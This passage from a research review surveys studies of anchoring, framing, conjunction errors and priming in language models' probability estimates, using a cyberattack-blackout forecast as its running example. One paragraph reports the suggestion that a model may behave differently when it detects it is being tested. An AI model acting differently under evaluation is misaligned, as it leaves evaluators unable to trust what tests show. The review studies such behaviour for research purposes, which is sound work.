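In all six versions, the median index was 0.000 on general knowledge and between 0.90 and 1.01 on the invented quantities. Mentioning the study raised the index for invented quantities slightly, from 0.90–0.96 to 0.98–1.01. In Bose's conformity experiment, by contrast, the same model went along with the group only when the prompt named the experiment. Since the model copied anchors even when the prompt didn't mention the study, acting as a psychology subject is a poor explanation for the anchoring.

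The model did not always copy the anchor. In 3 to 4% of the answers about invented quantities, it apparently treated a very small anchor as implausible and gave an estimate many orders of magnitude larger. This fits Bose's suggestion that the model was using the only information it had. Bose argues that people rely partly on an anchor even when they know something about the subject, whereas the model either ignored the anchor or adopted it.

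Huang and colleagues come closer to testing that middle ground. Their dataset, SynAnchors, has 100 questions that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 helped to write. Human reviewers selected questions that common models would be unlikely to know, and ran tests to check this. A model may not know how many fjords Norway has, but it knows what a fjord is and roughly how long the coast is. The researchers put each question to a model up to 100 times per condition. They counted a question as anchored if the effect was statistically significant and large enough, which meant an index above 0.4 for comparison questions and an average change above 20% for unrelated numbers. Five of the 11 models show the range:

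| Model | Index, comparison questions | Average change, unrelated numbers | Questions anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.62 | 62% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 0.46 | 23% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 11% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 11% | 25% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters, reasoning | 0.32 | 8% | 22% |

These indices fall between Bose's two extremes, and some are close to the human range. R1 could have averaged 0.28 by giving the anchor a weight of 0.28 on every question, or by copying the anchor on 28% of the questions and ignoring it on the rest. 32% of R1's comparison questions counted as anchored, which is compatible with either pattern.

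The averages are probably also somewhat too high. Huang and colleagues ignored the sign of each index, so a shift away from the anchor counted as much as a shift towards it. They measured the effect of unrelated numbers as the average size of the change between paired answers, and a model that answers inconsistently will show some change even if the number has no effect. The last column is more reliable than the two before it because it requires statistical significance.

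### Confidence without accuracy

Language models are usually confident when they have the relevant knowledge, so either knowledge or confidence could protect them from an anchor. Owusu and Feldman (2026) separated the two in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, testing six open models with seven or eight billion parameters on 50 factual questions from human anchoring studies. In one question, they asked how old Mahatma Gandhi was when he died, either with no anchor or after a sentence stating that a slot machine had stopped on 64 or on 79. For each question, they computed how a model's probability was spread over nine candidate answers.

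They took the probability of the model's most probable answer, without an anchor, as its confidence. They measured the anchor's effect as how much probability moved from some answers to others. If the slot machine's number moved 10 percentage points of probability from 78 to 79, the effect would be 0.10.

Anchors moved models less when the models were more confident. An increase of one standard deviation in confidence was associated with a decrease of about 0.04 in the probability moved. Accuracy made no detectable difference once the analysis included confidence, so anchors moved confidently wrong models about as little as confidently right ones. The main results held when Owusu and Feldman extended the test to 99 questions. Confidence was also more consistently linked to smaller shifts in models with further training, either to follow instructions or to imitate a stronger reasoning model,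 than in base models.

Resistance to anchors is therefore a poor test of whether an estimate is based on causes. A model that answered 1% to every question about catastrophes would have an anchoring index of 0.

High anchors had a stronger effect than low ones. In the models trained to follow instructions, 78% to 86% of the shifts after a high anchor went towards it, compared with 50% to 64% after a low anchor. At 50%, the answer was as likely to move away from the low anchor as towards it. If the same holds for forecasts, errors from irrelevant numbers would tend to raise estimates. Estimates for rare events would be especially prone to this, since a forecast of 1% can fall by at most one percentage point.

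### Random numbers and reliable ones

It is reasonable for a model to give an anchor more weight when it has less information about the question, if the anchor is informative. A number from a slot machine is uninformative, so the model should give it no weight, however uncertain its estimate is. One way to distinguish reasonable use of a number from bias is therefore to show the model the same number attributed to different sources.

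Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, did this with 50 factual questions, 30 of them from SynAnchors, and published the plan before collecting the main data. The high anchor was one and a half times the true value, and the low anchor was the true value divided by one and a half. In some prompts the number came from an unrelated random-number generator, and in others from a "reliable reference source". Jhang calculated the index from logarithms, so that it compares ratios instead of differences:

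> log index = ln(estimate after high anchor ÷ estimate after low anchor) ÷ ln(high anchor ÷ low anchor)

If the true value is 300, the anchors are 450 and 200. A model that answers 330 after the high anchor and 280 after the low one has an index of 0.164 ÷ 0.811, or about 0.20.

When Jhang asked for a single answer, the average index for random numbers was about 0.95 in Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The model treated the random number almost as if it were the answer, even though the questions were about real facts. The index was 0.04 in gpt-oss-120b, which agrees with Bose's result for the same model on general knowledge. The index was also small in two much more recent commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5.

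The result for GPT-6.1 Sol is weaker evidence than the result for Claude Sonnet 5.5 that a current model can be unaffected by a random number. In trials before the main experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol answered so many questions correctly that Jhang dropped the anchoring hypotheses for it from the planned tests, and did the same for two versions of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. An anchor can't have much effect on a model that can already answer the question. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not answer enough questions correctly for Jhang to drop its hypotheses, and its index for random numbers was not reliably above zero.

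The reliable-source condition has a similar problem. Both of the supposedly reliable numbers were wrong by a factor of 1.5, so ignoring them was also reasonable for a model that had learned the true value. The contrast between the two labels would be more informative on questions whose answers nobody can look up, such as forecasts. Borjigin and colleagues' 2026 benchmark, AnchorBench, also separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones, and Jhang calls it the earlier work most relevant to this design.

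### Reasoning and asking again

Studies disagree about whether written reasoning reduces anchoring. Huang and colleagues found the lowest shares of anchored questions in the two reasoning models they tested. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had models negotiate prices and instructed the seller to use anchoring. Reasoning models were again less susceptible. But reasoning models also tend to be larger, newer or better informed, so comparisons between models can't show that the reasoning itself helped.

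In *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), Kraishan varied the amount of reasoning directly. Kraishan gave seven models from four companies five anchoring problems from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), a benchmark by Simon Malberg and colleagues, and recorded how many reasoning tokens they used. Each problem describes a manager's situation and asks for an estimate on an 11-point percentage scale. In the anchored version, the model first has to compare the quantity with a given number.

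All seven models' answers moved towards the anchor, by an average of 0.163 of the length of the scale, or about 16 percentage points. (This is not an anchoring index, because Kraishan did not divide by the distance to the anchor.) More reasoning did not reliably reduce the effect. The cleanest comparison was within Claude Haiku 4.5, which used no reasoning tokens in one condition and averaged between 437 and 620 in the others. GPT-5.1 averaged fewer than 120 reasoning tokens even at the highest setting, so the experiment provides little evidence about models that reason for much longer.

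The disagreement may come more from the questions than from the reasoning. A model that thinks longer about Norway's coastline can recall evidence about fjords, but a short description of a manager's situation may give it nothing to reason from except the anchor. If so, reasoning would help much with an unprecedented event only when the model knows something about the causes.

Simple instructions have not done much better. In the GPT models of 2024, anchoring persisted even when researchers told the models to ignore the anchor or to reason step by step. Kraishan asked models to repeat every number in the prompt before answering. This reduced anchoring in all five problems, but by only 0.015 on average, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Huang and colleagues tested a two-stage prompt that had the model set a standard for its thinking before answering. The share of anchored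 questions fell from 35% to 25% in Llama 3.1 8B but stayed at about 40% in Qwen2.5 7B. Supplying helpful background knowledge raised Llama's share to 51%.

Another idea is to ask for several estimates at once and average them. In Jhang's experiment, asking for five weighted estimates reduced Qwen3-8B's index for random numbers from 0.95 to 0.34 but increased gpt-oss-120b's from 0.04 to 0.20. Asking for five estimates may lead a model that would otherwise have repeated the right answer to give different ones, using the anchor to generate them, but the experiment did not test this.

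Jhang's other experiments suggest that the format can make estimates less accurate. On probability problems with calculable answers, asking for five weighted estimates instead of one increased the average error by 5.5 percentage points. About half of this increase came from asking for the weights, which added 2.75 points compared with asking for five estimates alone. Using the weights instead of taking a plain average of the same five numbers made a difference of only 0.05 points. In another test, Jhang told models that something had happened and then asked how likely it was. With the five-estimate format, gpt-oss-120b's answers were 10.7 points further from 100%, while Claude Sonnet 5.5's were 4.2 points closer. *Hearsay or Fact?* had found fewer extreme answers with this format in every set-up, but Jhang's results show that less extreme answers can be less accurate.

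### Anchoring inside the model

Two groups have looked for the internal activity that carries the anchor's influence. Huang and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten questions where it showed anchoring. They disrupted the model's internal activity and then restored it one place at a time to see which places brought back the original answer. The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only in the early layers, before the middle. They describe the effect as shallow and suggest that other information can dilute it later.

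Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, found that anchors influence answers through different layers in different models. They turned 100 factual questions into multiple-choice questions whose nine options included the true value and both anchors. For each question, they compared a prompt containing a slot-machine number with a matching prompt that had a string of X's in its place. They then ranked the connections between the model's components by how much each contributed to the anchor's option gaining on the correct one. In two Llama models, most of the influence ran through early layers, as Huang and colleagues had found, but in two Qwen models it ran through middle and late layers.

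Within each model, low and high anchors worked through much the same connections. About two thirds of the top 5% were the same for both. Connections identified using low anchors also accounted for most of the effect of high anchors, and vice versa. So a single mechanism in each model seems to produce both effects.

Further training changed the path by which the anchor affected Qwen's answers. When Owusu and colleagues kept only the top 5% of connections, these recovered 92% of the low anchor's effect in the base model but only 29% in the version trained to follow instructions. Someone who found a way to block anchoring in one version of a model would therefore have to test it again in the next.

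These experiments do not show whether the route is specific to irrelevant numbers. A forecaster should use some numbers in the prompt, such as last year's failure rate. If relevant and irrelevant numbers affect the estimate through the same connections, blocking those connections would reduce anchoring but also make the model worse at using evidence.

### From quantities to unprecedented events

Anchors influence models most when the models know little or lack confidence. Unprecedented events have no past frequency for a model to learn, which suggests that an irrelevant number in the prompt should shift forecasts of them especially easily. This argument is reasonable but has several weak points.

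Bose's figures of 0.90 to 1.01 come from invented quantities, but models have partial knowledge about blackouts, so SynAnchors's figures are more relevant to a blackout forecast. It would be wrong to expect a model to copy whatever percentage it saw before the question.

Confidence protects a model from anchoring, and a model can be confident even about an event with no precedent. If training has made it almost certain that catastrophes do not happen, its answer might stay at 1% whatever the user's phone battery level is. The anchor would then have no effect, but for a reason unrelated to the causes of blackouts. Inferring that a model is easily anchored because an event has no precedent therefore requires checking that the model's probability really is spread over many answers.

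There is also the problem of converting an index for quantities into an effect on probabilities. Suppose a model would give the blackout a probability of 1%, and the user first mentions a phone battery at 40%. The anchor might pull the estimate in percentage points, as in the ordinary index, or in ratios, as in Jhang's. The results are very different:

| Weight on the anchor | Estimate if the pull is in percentage points | Estimate if the pull is in ratios |
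|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.10 | 4.9% | 1.4% |
| 0.49 | 20% | 6.1% |
| 0.95 | 38% | 33% |

Before the experiment, Jhang set 0.10 as the smallest index of practical interest. That threshold seems fair for estimates of fjords or pelicans. For the blackout, however, an index of 0.10 could mean that a remark about a phone multiplies the estimate by five or that it barely changes it. Low indices on factual questions don't show which is true for the blackout, even for the best models.

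Some experiments have used percentages. Kraishan found a shift of about 16 points, but the anchors were part of the question and the model may have had little else to use. In a small pilot, Jhang put irrelevant high and low numbers before four problems about the combined probability for two groups. When GPT-4o-mini gave five estimates on the usual scale of 0 to 100, its average was 3.3 points higher after the high anchors than after the low ones. On a scale of 0 to 13, the difference was equivalent to 0.9 points. Irrelevant numbers may influence answers more on the familiar percentage scale, but four problems are too few to be sure, and the model could calculate the answers to all of them.

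Evidence from forecasts of real events is thinner still. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) includes a prompt that warns the model against anchoring when it gives a probability, but this does not test the effect of varying the anchor. The closest test is by Andrews and Sarkar. Some of their notes mentioned 70%, but they measured only how consistent the forecasts were with one another, and forecasts can become inconsistent without moving towards 70%. A direct test would have to ask the same question after a random low number and after a random high one, make it plain that both numbers were random, and compare the two probabilities.

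## Wording and vivid detail

The way someone describes an event can change a model's estimate of how likely it is. Suppose one user tells a model that American electricity companies stopped 95 of the last 100 serious attempts to break into their control systems, and another says that five of the last 100 attempts succeeded (invented figures). Both then ask for the probability of the nationwide blackout. They should get the same answer, because a probability should depend only on the event and the evidence, and both users gave the same evidence. If the second user gets a higher estimate, this is a *framing effect*, a change in the answer when the same facts appear in different but equivalent words.

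A third user asks for the probability that, before the end of 2030, China will invade Taiwan and a cyberattack will black out the continental United States. Every future that contains both events also contains the blackout, so:

> P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

An invasion of Taiwan would give someone a motive for an attack that causes a blackout, so mentioning the invasion makes the blackout easier to believe. A model that gave 1% to the blackout alone might give 3% to the invasion and the blackout together. Rating "A and B" as more probable than B is the *conjunction fallacy*. The mention of Taiwan could reasonably remind a forecaster of a danger they had overlooked, but they would then have to raise their estimate for the blackout alone to at least 3% as well.

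A description can also list an event's parts. *Support theory*, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, holds that people attach probabilities to descriptions, and not directly to events. Each description has some amount of support, *s*, which is the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability of A as opposed to B is then:

> P(A, B) = *s*(A) ÷ (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

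Splitting a description into parts tends to increase its total support, because each part brings its own evidence to mind. Suppose "a cyberattack causes the blackout" has a support of 2 and "there is no such blackout" has a support of 98, which gives a probability of 2%. If the forecaster instead considers an attack by a foreign government, by criminals and by anyone else, the supports might be 1.5, 1 and 0.5. They add up to 3, and the probability rises to about 3%, although the event is the same. This breaks additivity, the rule that an event's probability equals the sum of the probabilities of its mutually exclusive parts.

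The higher figure may still be the better one, since the forecaster may have forgotten about criminals until the list mentioned them. Additivity shows that the two answers can't both be right, but not which is wrong.

### Gains and losses

In the classic framing experiment, people choose between a sure outcome and a gamble with the same expected value. The experimenter describes the outcomes either as gains (lives saved) or as losses (deaths). In the original study, 72% of people chose the sure outcome with the gain wording, and 22% chose it with the loss wording.

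Bose gave this problem, about a disease outbreak, to gpt-oss-120b and measured the framing effect as the share of sure choices with the gain wording minus the share with the loss wording. In people, the effect is about 0.50. When the prompt presented the problem as a routine task, the effect was 0.02, because the model nearly always chose the sure outcome with either wording. When the prompt called the problem a framing study, the effect was 0.62. On an invented problem about a logistics failure, the effect was 0.02 when the prompt didn't mention a framing study and 0.79 when it did.

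If the model had been repeating the textbook percentages, the effect should have been larger on the textbook problem. Bose suggests that the model may have learned the expected result of framing experiments and reproduced it, or behaved differently because it detected that it was being tested. Each figure comes from a single scenario, so the difference between 0.62 and 0.79 could come from other differences between the two stories. The effect also depended heavily on the rest of the prompt. It reversed, to −0.32 on the disease problem and −0.46 on the invented one, when the prompt named the study and described the model as sceptical and comfortable disagreeing with others.

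Bose measured choices, but a model's probabilities can change while its choices stay the same. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a choice and a set of probabilities but no text. On the original framing problem, Jev chose the sure outcome in every response with the gain wording and in 97% of responses with the loss wording. Yet the loss wording raised the average probability it gave to the gamble by 34 percentage points. On an edited version of the problem, Jev chose the sure outcome in all 1,000 responses, and the loss wording lowered the gamble's probability by 11 points.

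These probabilities concern which option to select, so they are closer to a token probability than to a forecast. The experiment still helps in judging what counts as a large shift. Imperatrice and colleagues collected 250 responses for each wording and order of the options, and the 95% confidence intervals for the shifts extended only about half a point either side. Random variation between runs can't explain either the 34-point shift or the reversal on the edited problem. The framing effect may still differ from one story to another, even when this variation is small.

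Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, found the opposite pattern. Models viewed images unrelated to the investment, then chose between a safe and a risky asset. Positive images increased risky choices by 16.8 percentage points but had little effect on the probability the models gave that the risky asset was good. So a model might give the same probability of a blackout after either description but still change its advice about buying a generator.

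Jhang tested the effect of framing on stated probabilities by giving four models problems that listed either the success rates of two groups or the equivalent failure rates. In both versions, the models had to give the combined probability of success. When they answered directly, their answers to the two versions differed by 9.2 points on average. The difference disappeared when they wrote out the arithmetic first.

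Other kinds of written reasoning were less helpful. In an earlier experiment, Jhang had models answer on unusual scales, such as 0 to 13. When one template asked GPT-4o-mini for a starting estimate, an adjustment for the evidence, and then a final answer, the difference between the two versions grew from 13 to 33 points. In gpt-oss-120b, the difference was less than a quarter of a point in every format.

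Arithmetic works here because the problems have exact answers, and some of the original difference may have come from models not converting failures into successes. A model can easily calculate that stopping 95 of 100 break-ins means letting in five, but it has to judge, without a calculation, how much those five should affect the probability of a nationwide blackout.

### Do models respond to the words or the logic?

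The best-known conjunction problem, from a 1983 paper by Tversky and Kahneman, describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination and social justice. People tend to think she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman also asked about future events. One question was whether the tennis player Björn Borg, if he reached the 1981 Wimbledon final, would be more likely to lose the first set or to lose the first set but win the match.

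*Meaningless is better* (Chadimová, Jurášek and Kliegr, 2024) lists three possible explanations for the mistake. People may judge probability by how well a description matches a familiar type, which is a form of surface similarity. They may misunderstand "and", for instance by taking "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Or they may average the probabilities of the two parts. If an invasion of Taiwan has a probability of 15% and a nationwide blackout 1%, the average is 8%, but the probability of both can't be higher than 1%.

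Early chatbots made the mistake often. *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023) tested ChatGPT with a new story, so that the model could not simply recall the answer to the Linda problem. In the story, a woman with long hair and a colourful coat sits reading in a café. ChatGPT judged her more likely to be "an artist who likes to read" than "an artist" in 18 of 20 trials, while 10 of 20 people made the same choice. More capable models did not immediately do better on such problems. In *Humans in Humans Out*, Koralus and Wang-Maścianica (2023) gave OpenAI's models 61 problems in reasoning and judgement, and the rate of human-like mistakes rose from 18% in GPT-3 to 34% in GPT-4.

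To find out what the models were responding to, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, changed the words of conjunction problems while keeping the logic the same. One of their examples describes Kai, a community leader of Pacific Islander descent who wants to preserve his cultural heritage. The question is whether he is more likely to work in law enforcement, or to work in law enforcement and belong to cultural preservation organisations. In the altered version, the extra detail is that he is learning the ukulele. (This is perhaps not the best choice of an irrelevant detail for a Pacific Islander.)

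GPT-4o was given 400 such problems in two versions, one with an extra detail that fitted the story and one with an irrelevant detail. When it answered directly, it solved 360 problems only in the irrelevant version and five only in the fitting version. Its correct answers about irrelevant details are poor evidence of logical reasoning, because a model that judged by resemblance would also reject a detail that didn't fit. Logic and resemblance give different answers only when the detail fits, and GPT-4o got at least 90% of those versions wrong. When told to think step by step, it solved 281 problems only in the irrelevant version, down from 360. After three worked examples, it solved nearly all the problems in both versions.

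The choice of worked example also affected how many problems models solved. Jiang and colleagues gave models either the Linda problem with its answer or the same problem about someone called Bob. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 solved 253 of 500 new problems after the Linda example but not after the Bob example, and only 18 the other way round. Both examples teach the same rule, so the model apparently relied on having seen the Linda problem before. The Linda example gave GPT-4o no such advantage when it answered directly, but a smaller one when it reasoned step by step.

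In a third test, Jiang and colleagues replaced celebrities with unknown people. One question was whether, if Taylor Swift tours in 2027, it is more likely that her first show will be a flop, or that it will be a flop but she will eventually sell over a million tickets. Swift's fame is a good reason to expect high ticket sales, but it can't make a flop followed by high sales more likely than a flop alone. They conclude that famous names frequently mislead models. The evidence is fairly weak, though, since replacing the names made a statistically significant difference in only 19 of 54 combinations of model and prompting method.

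Chadimová and colleagues hid the suggestive words altogether. They replaced words in the café story with codes, so that the woman became X and her long hair became "cdf14". In one version they added neutral descriptions, such as "a type of occupation", and in another they did not. The number of correct answers was:

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gemini | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original words | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
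| Codes with descriptions | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Codes alone | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Replacing the words with codes helped overall, but GPT-4 and Gemini did well on opposite versions. This is hard to explain if the codes simply made the logic clearer, because a model that followed the conjunction rule would have got every version right. The prompts may partly explain the difference. In both coded versions, Chadimová and colleagues told the models that the hobby was "possibly linked" to what X was doing, which restored some of the resemblance that the codes had removed. Gemini's first score is also misleading, because the model declined to choose in 19 of the 20 trials.

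### Forecasts by newer models

Newer models do better, including on questions about elections. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, used a survey taken shortly before the 2020 presidential election, in which Americans estimated the chances of Joe Biden and Donald Trump winning various states, alone and in combination. They asked GPT-5 the same 78 questions 553 times, each time telling it to answer as a person with the age, gender, education and home state of one of the participants.

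People gave "A and B" a higher probability than at least one of the two events alone in 58.5% of cases, and GPT-5 did so in 18.8%. People's violations were also more often severe, with the combination rated more probable than each event alone in 37% of them, compared with 0.5% of GPT-5's.

GPT-5 had probably learned the result of the 2020 election in training, so Imannezhad and colleagues ran a version about the 2028 election, with unnamed Democratic and Republican candidates and 100 of the participant profiles. The rate of violations was even lower, at 12.9%. This is good evidence that GPT-5 can give fairly coherent estimates for events that have not happened yet. But presidential elections are a familiar kind of event, and the questions contained no story that might make a combination seem more typical.

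Some of GPT-5's violations may also have been noise. Imannezhad and colleagues counted any excess, however small, as a violation. Suppose GPT-5 gives Biden an 8% chance of winning Missouri and makes it almost certain that he would win Ohio if he did. The probability of winning both should then be just under 8%, but a little random variation could push the answer to 9%, which would count as a violation even if the model could apply the rule correctly. GPT-5's excesses were small on average, which fits this explanation, although Imannezhad and colleagues think its mistakes have a more systematic cause.

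Jhang measured the excess using 20 newly written character sketches. In one, Tomasz spends nearly every weekend hiking with a camera and keeps a list of every bird he has seen. The model estimates the probability that he drives a long-haul truck and the probability that he both drives one and belongs to a birdwatching club. The excess is the second estimate minus the first, so a positive excess means the model has broken the conjunction rule.

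Models either gave all the related probabilities in one response or gave each in a separate conversation. Asking separately raised the average excess in all four current commercial configurations that Jhang tested for this:

| | Increase in excess when asked separately |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.3 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.5 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning effort | 3.3 points |
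| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning effort | 3.4 points |

All of these are below the five points that Jhang had set in advance as the smallest difference of practical interest. They also don't show that the models usually committed the fallacy. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the high-effort version of Gemini gave the combination the lower probability on average, even when the questions came separately.

A model given both statements together can account for one including the other, which may be why the excess was smaller. The experiment can't confirm this, because separate conversations also add random variation between answers. That variation should mostly cancel out in an average, but it could easily reverse the order of two close estimates in a single pair. Someone who asks on Monday about a blackout and on Friday about an invasion with a blackout is in the separate condition. A shift of two or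 three points would turn a 1% estimate into 3% or 4%, though Jhang's sketches describe ordinary people and the shift may be smaller for very rare events.

None of these experiments takes live forecasting questions, rewords them without changing their meaning, and compares the resulting shifts in probability with the model's noise floor. The 2028 election questions come closest, but they test whether different probabilities are consistent with each other, and each question has only one wording.

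### An event and its parts

The same election study comes closest to testing support theory. The probability of "A or B" can't be lower than the probability of either A or B alone, because the combination includes both. People broke this rule in 57.5% of cases, while GPT-5 broke it in 18.7%, or 14.7% in the 2028 version.

This is a more serious mistake than the one support theory describes. In the theory, people rate an event as less probable than the sum of its parts, but here they sometimes rated it as less probable than a single part. But the questions always named both events. A proper test would compare a general description, such as "a cyberattack", with a list of the possible attackers. GPT-5 could pass the election test and still give a higher probability when given the list.

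Support theory also predicts that the probabilities of an event and its opposite will add up to 100%. GPT-5's estimates for Biden and Trump in the same state added up to almost exactly 100%, while people's missed it by an average of about 25 points. But Imannezhad and colleagues showed GPT-5 its seven most recent answers, to imitate human memory, which made this easier. The six questions about single states came first, so its earlier answers to them were all visible. When it estimated Trump's chance in Ohio after Biden's, it could subtract the earlier answer from 100%. The result shows that GPT-5 can apply the rule that the two figures should add up to 100%, but not that its estimates would do so if it gave them in separate conversations.

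### When a model recognises the experiment

Training data contain the Linda problem, its correct answer and many explanations of why people get it wrong. A model can therefore answer it correctly from memory and still make the mistake on a new problem. Jev, for example, chose the right answer to the original problem in all 500 responses, but when the person, occupation and activist group were changed, it chose the wrong answer in all 500, with an average confidence of about 95%. Imperatrice and colleagues then collected 15,000 more responses to 30 conjunction problems, and 54% of them broke the conjunction rule. Jev's accuracy varied greatly with the wording and the order of the options.

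Jev makes quick decisions without written reasoning, so its error rate may be a poor guide to models that reason first. But the gap between the two versions would be a problem for any test that relied on the famous one. *Analyzing Large language models chatbots* (2024) found that chatbots identified the conjunction fallacy only in variations on the Linda problem, and sometimes gave the wrong answer even after naming it.

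Recognizing a study can also lead a model to show the effect. In Bose's experiment, gpt-oss-120b showed almost no framing effect until the prompt named the study. But Jiang and colleagues found that models avoided the conjunction fallacy more often when the prompt mentioned it or explained how to reason about it. The difference may come from the role the prompt gives the model. A model that has read about framing studies and logic quizzes could respond as each seems to require, showing the effect expected of a study participant or avoiding the error a quiz is testing for.

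A model can even apply the famous answer to the Linda problem to a question where it doesn't apply. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) includes a version that states that Linda is active in the feminist movement, then asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or to be active in the feminist movement. Neither option is a conjunction, and the question already contains the answer. The paper gives the response from o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, as an example of reasoning contaminated by the original puzzle.

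## Background text and retrieved news

A forecasting question usually reaches a model along with other text. The user may have already asked about power cuts or pasted in an article about hackers, and many forecasting systems search for news and add it to the prompt. This text can be about the same topic as the question and still contain nothing that should change the estimate. If it changes the estimate anyway, by making a topic or mood more prominent, psychologists call the effect *priming*.

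When language models write freely, irrelevant details from the prompt can leak into their output. *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (Gonen, Blevins and colleagues, 2024) measured this leakage in 13 leading models of the time. For example, a model told that someone likes yellow may make that person a school bus driver. Larger models may be no better, since *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) cites a follow-up by Smilga in which they leaked more. But picking up themes from a prompt can be harmless in a story, and these studies did not ask models for judgements.

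### One sentence about somebody else

Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, tested judgements by having five open models fill a blank with a masculine or feminine pronoun in 360 short sentences. In one, a mechanic calls a customer to report that ___ has finished the repair, and nothing indicates the mechanic's gender. In some runs, the researchers added an earlier sentence in which the mechanic calls about "his" or "her" car. That pronoun refers to the customer, so it gives no evidence about the mechanic's gender.

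All five models tended to repeat the customer's gender, and in most of them the customer's pronoun predicted the answer better than anything else the researchers measured. Without the extra sentence, four of the five models' choices followed common stereotypes about the people described, which are at least a crude base rate. When the sentence was added, the link to stereotypes weakened and mostly disappeared.

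Copying the pronoun doesn't fully explain the models' answers. Kumar and colleagues tested mathematically whether the answers had stable probabilities that the extra pronoun only raised or lowered. In 19% to 52% of sentence pairs, depending on the model, the answers depended on the pronoun in a way that such shifts couldn't produce.

Sentences about the customer changed the answers more than unrelated sentences did, except in Llama. Their resemblance to the question may explain the difference, but the unrelated sentences also contained no pronouns. The models may therefore have been responding to a possible answer in the text, as they do with an anchor, and not to the shared scene.

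### A model's own earlier answers

A conversation also contains whatever the model has already answered. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured how one answer affects the next in 22 open models with up to about 72 billion parameters. The questions came in pairs about the same thing, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess physically demanding?" Armstrong filled in the first answer, "Yes" or "No", as if the model had given it, and then measured the *coupling*:

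> coupling = log-odds of "Yes" to the second question after a first "Yes" − log-odds of "Yes" after a first "No"

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The difference between the 1% and 4% blackout estimates is about 1.4 on this scale.

Armstrong chose the first answer, so it contained no information about chess. A speaker who wanted to be consistent would still take it into account, so letting it affect the second answer is less clearly a mistake than guessing the mechanic's gender from the customer's. Similar wording did not fully explain the coupling. Armstrong could predict the coupling from how similar the model's internal activity was for the two questions' answers, even after controlling for how similar the questions' text was.

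The effect depended on one pattern of internal activity shared by all the topics, from foods to social groups. Removing this pattern left at most 17% of the coupling in any model, while removing a random one left most of it. The pattern sometimes pushed the second answer away from the first, and it did so on more questions in models trained to follow instructions than in the matching base models.

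So a model may answer differently when asked whether hackers could black out the United States if the user has first asked the same question about Ukraine. The size of the change is hard to guess from these results, because they measure the token probabilities of one-word answers, and a model that reasons before giving a number might behave differently.

### Long texts and distressed users

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had six models take sides on 51 political survey questions, read up to 80,000 words of political writing, and answer the questions again. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers, Claude 4 Sonnet 18.4%, GPT-5 13.5% and gpt-oss-120b 6.7%. Models that researched the topics themselves usually changed fewer answers, between 1.7% and 10.8%. Geng and colleagues think this is because models doing their own research collect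 short excerpts and summaries instead of whole books.

Political books contain arguments, so some of these changes may have been reasonable. To check whether on-topic content caused them, the researchers hid the sentences most similar to each survey topic and repeated the test on a smaller set of texts and topics. Hiding them made no consistent difference. With conservative texts, Grok 4's answers shifted by 87% when the 10 most similar sentences were hidden and by 90% when the 200 most similar were. The researchers conclude that a text's overall framing matters more than specific information about the topic.

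Another possible explanation for the result is that the books contained far more persuasive material than was needed to change Grok's answers. The 10 closest sentences alone produced a shift of 77%. Two hundred sentences are also a small part of a long book, and choosing them by similarity could miss an argument that bears on gun control without mentioning guns.

The emotional tone of a prompt can change a model's answer even when the facts stay the same. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) tested six commercial models on cases of people about to make hasty decisions. One was a 29-year-old office worker with about 500 followers who planned to quit and write full-time. Five of the models endorsed such decisions more when the messages expressed emotion, while Claude Opus showed no significant change.

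This could be priming, but the models may equally have been reassuring someone who wanted comfort. If a user is frightened of a blackout, priming would probably raise the model's probability estimate, whereas reassurance might lower it. The experiment measured endorsement, not probability, so it does not show which would happen.

### How a forecasting system chooses its news

In a *retrieval-augmented forecaster*, the system itself chooses the background text. It searches for news articles, gives them to a language model and asks for a probability. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, built three such systems, following a 2024 design by Halawi and colleagues. The basic version works like this:

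1. The language model writes five search queries for the question.
2. The system compares the queries and the question with a collection of 17.4 million articles, and retrieves the 20 whose text is most similar.
3. The model rates each article's relevance from 1 to 6. The system keeps those rated 4 or higher, up to a maximum of ten.
4. The model summarises the articles in bullet points.
5. The model reasons its way to a forecast five times, and the system reports the median.

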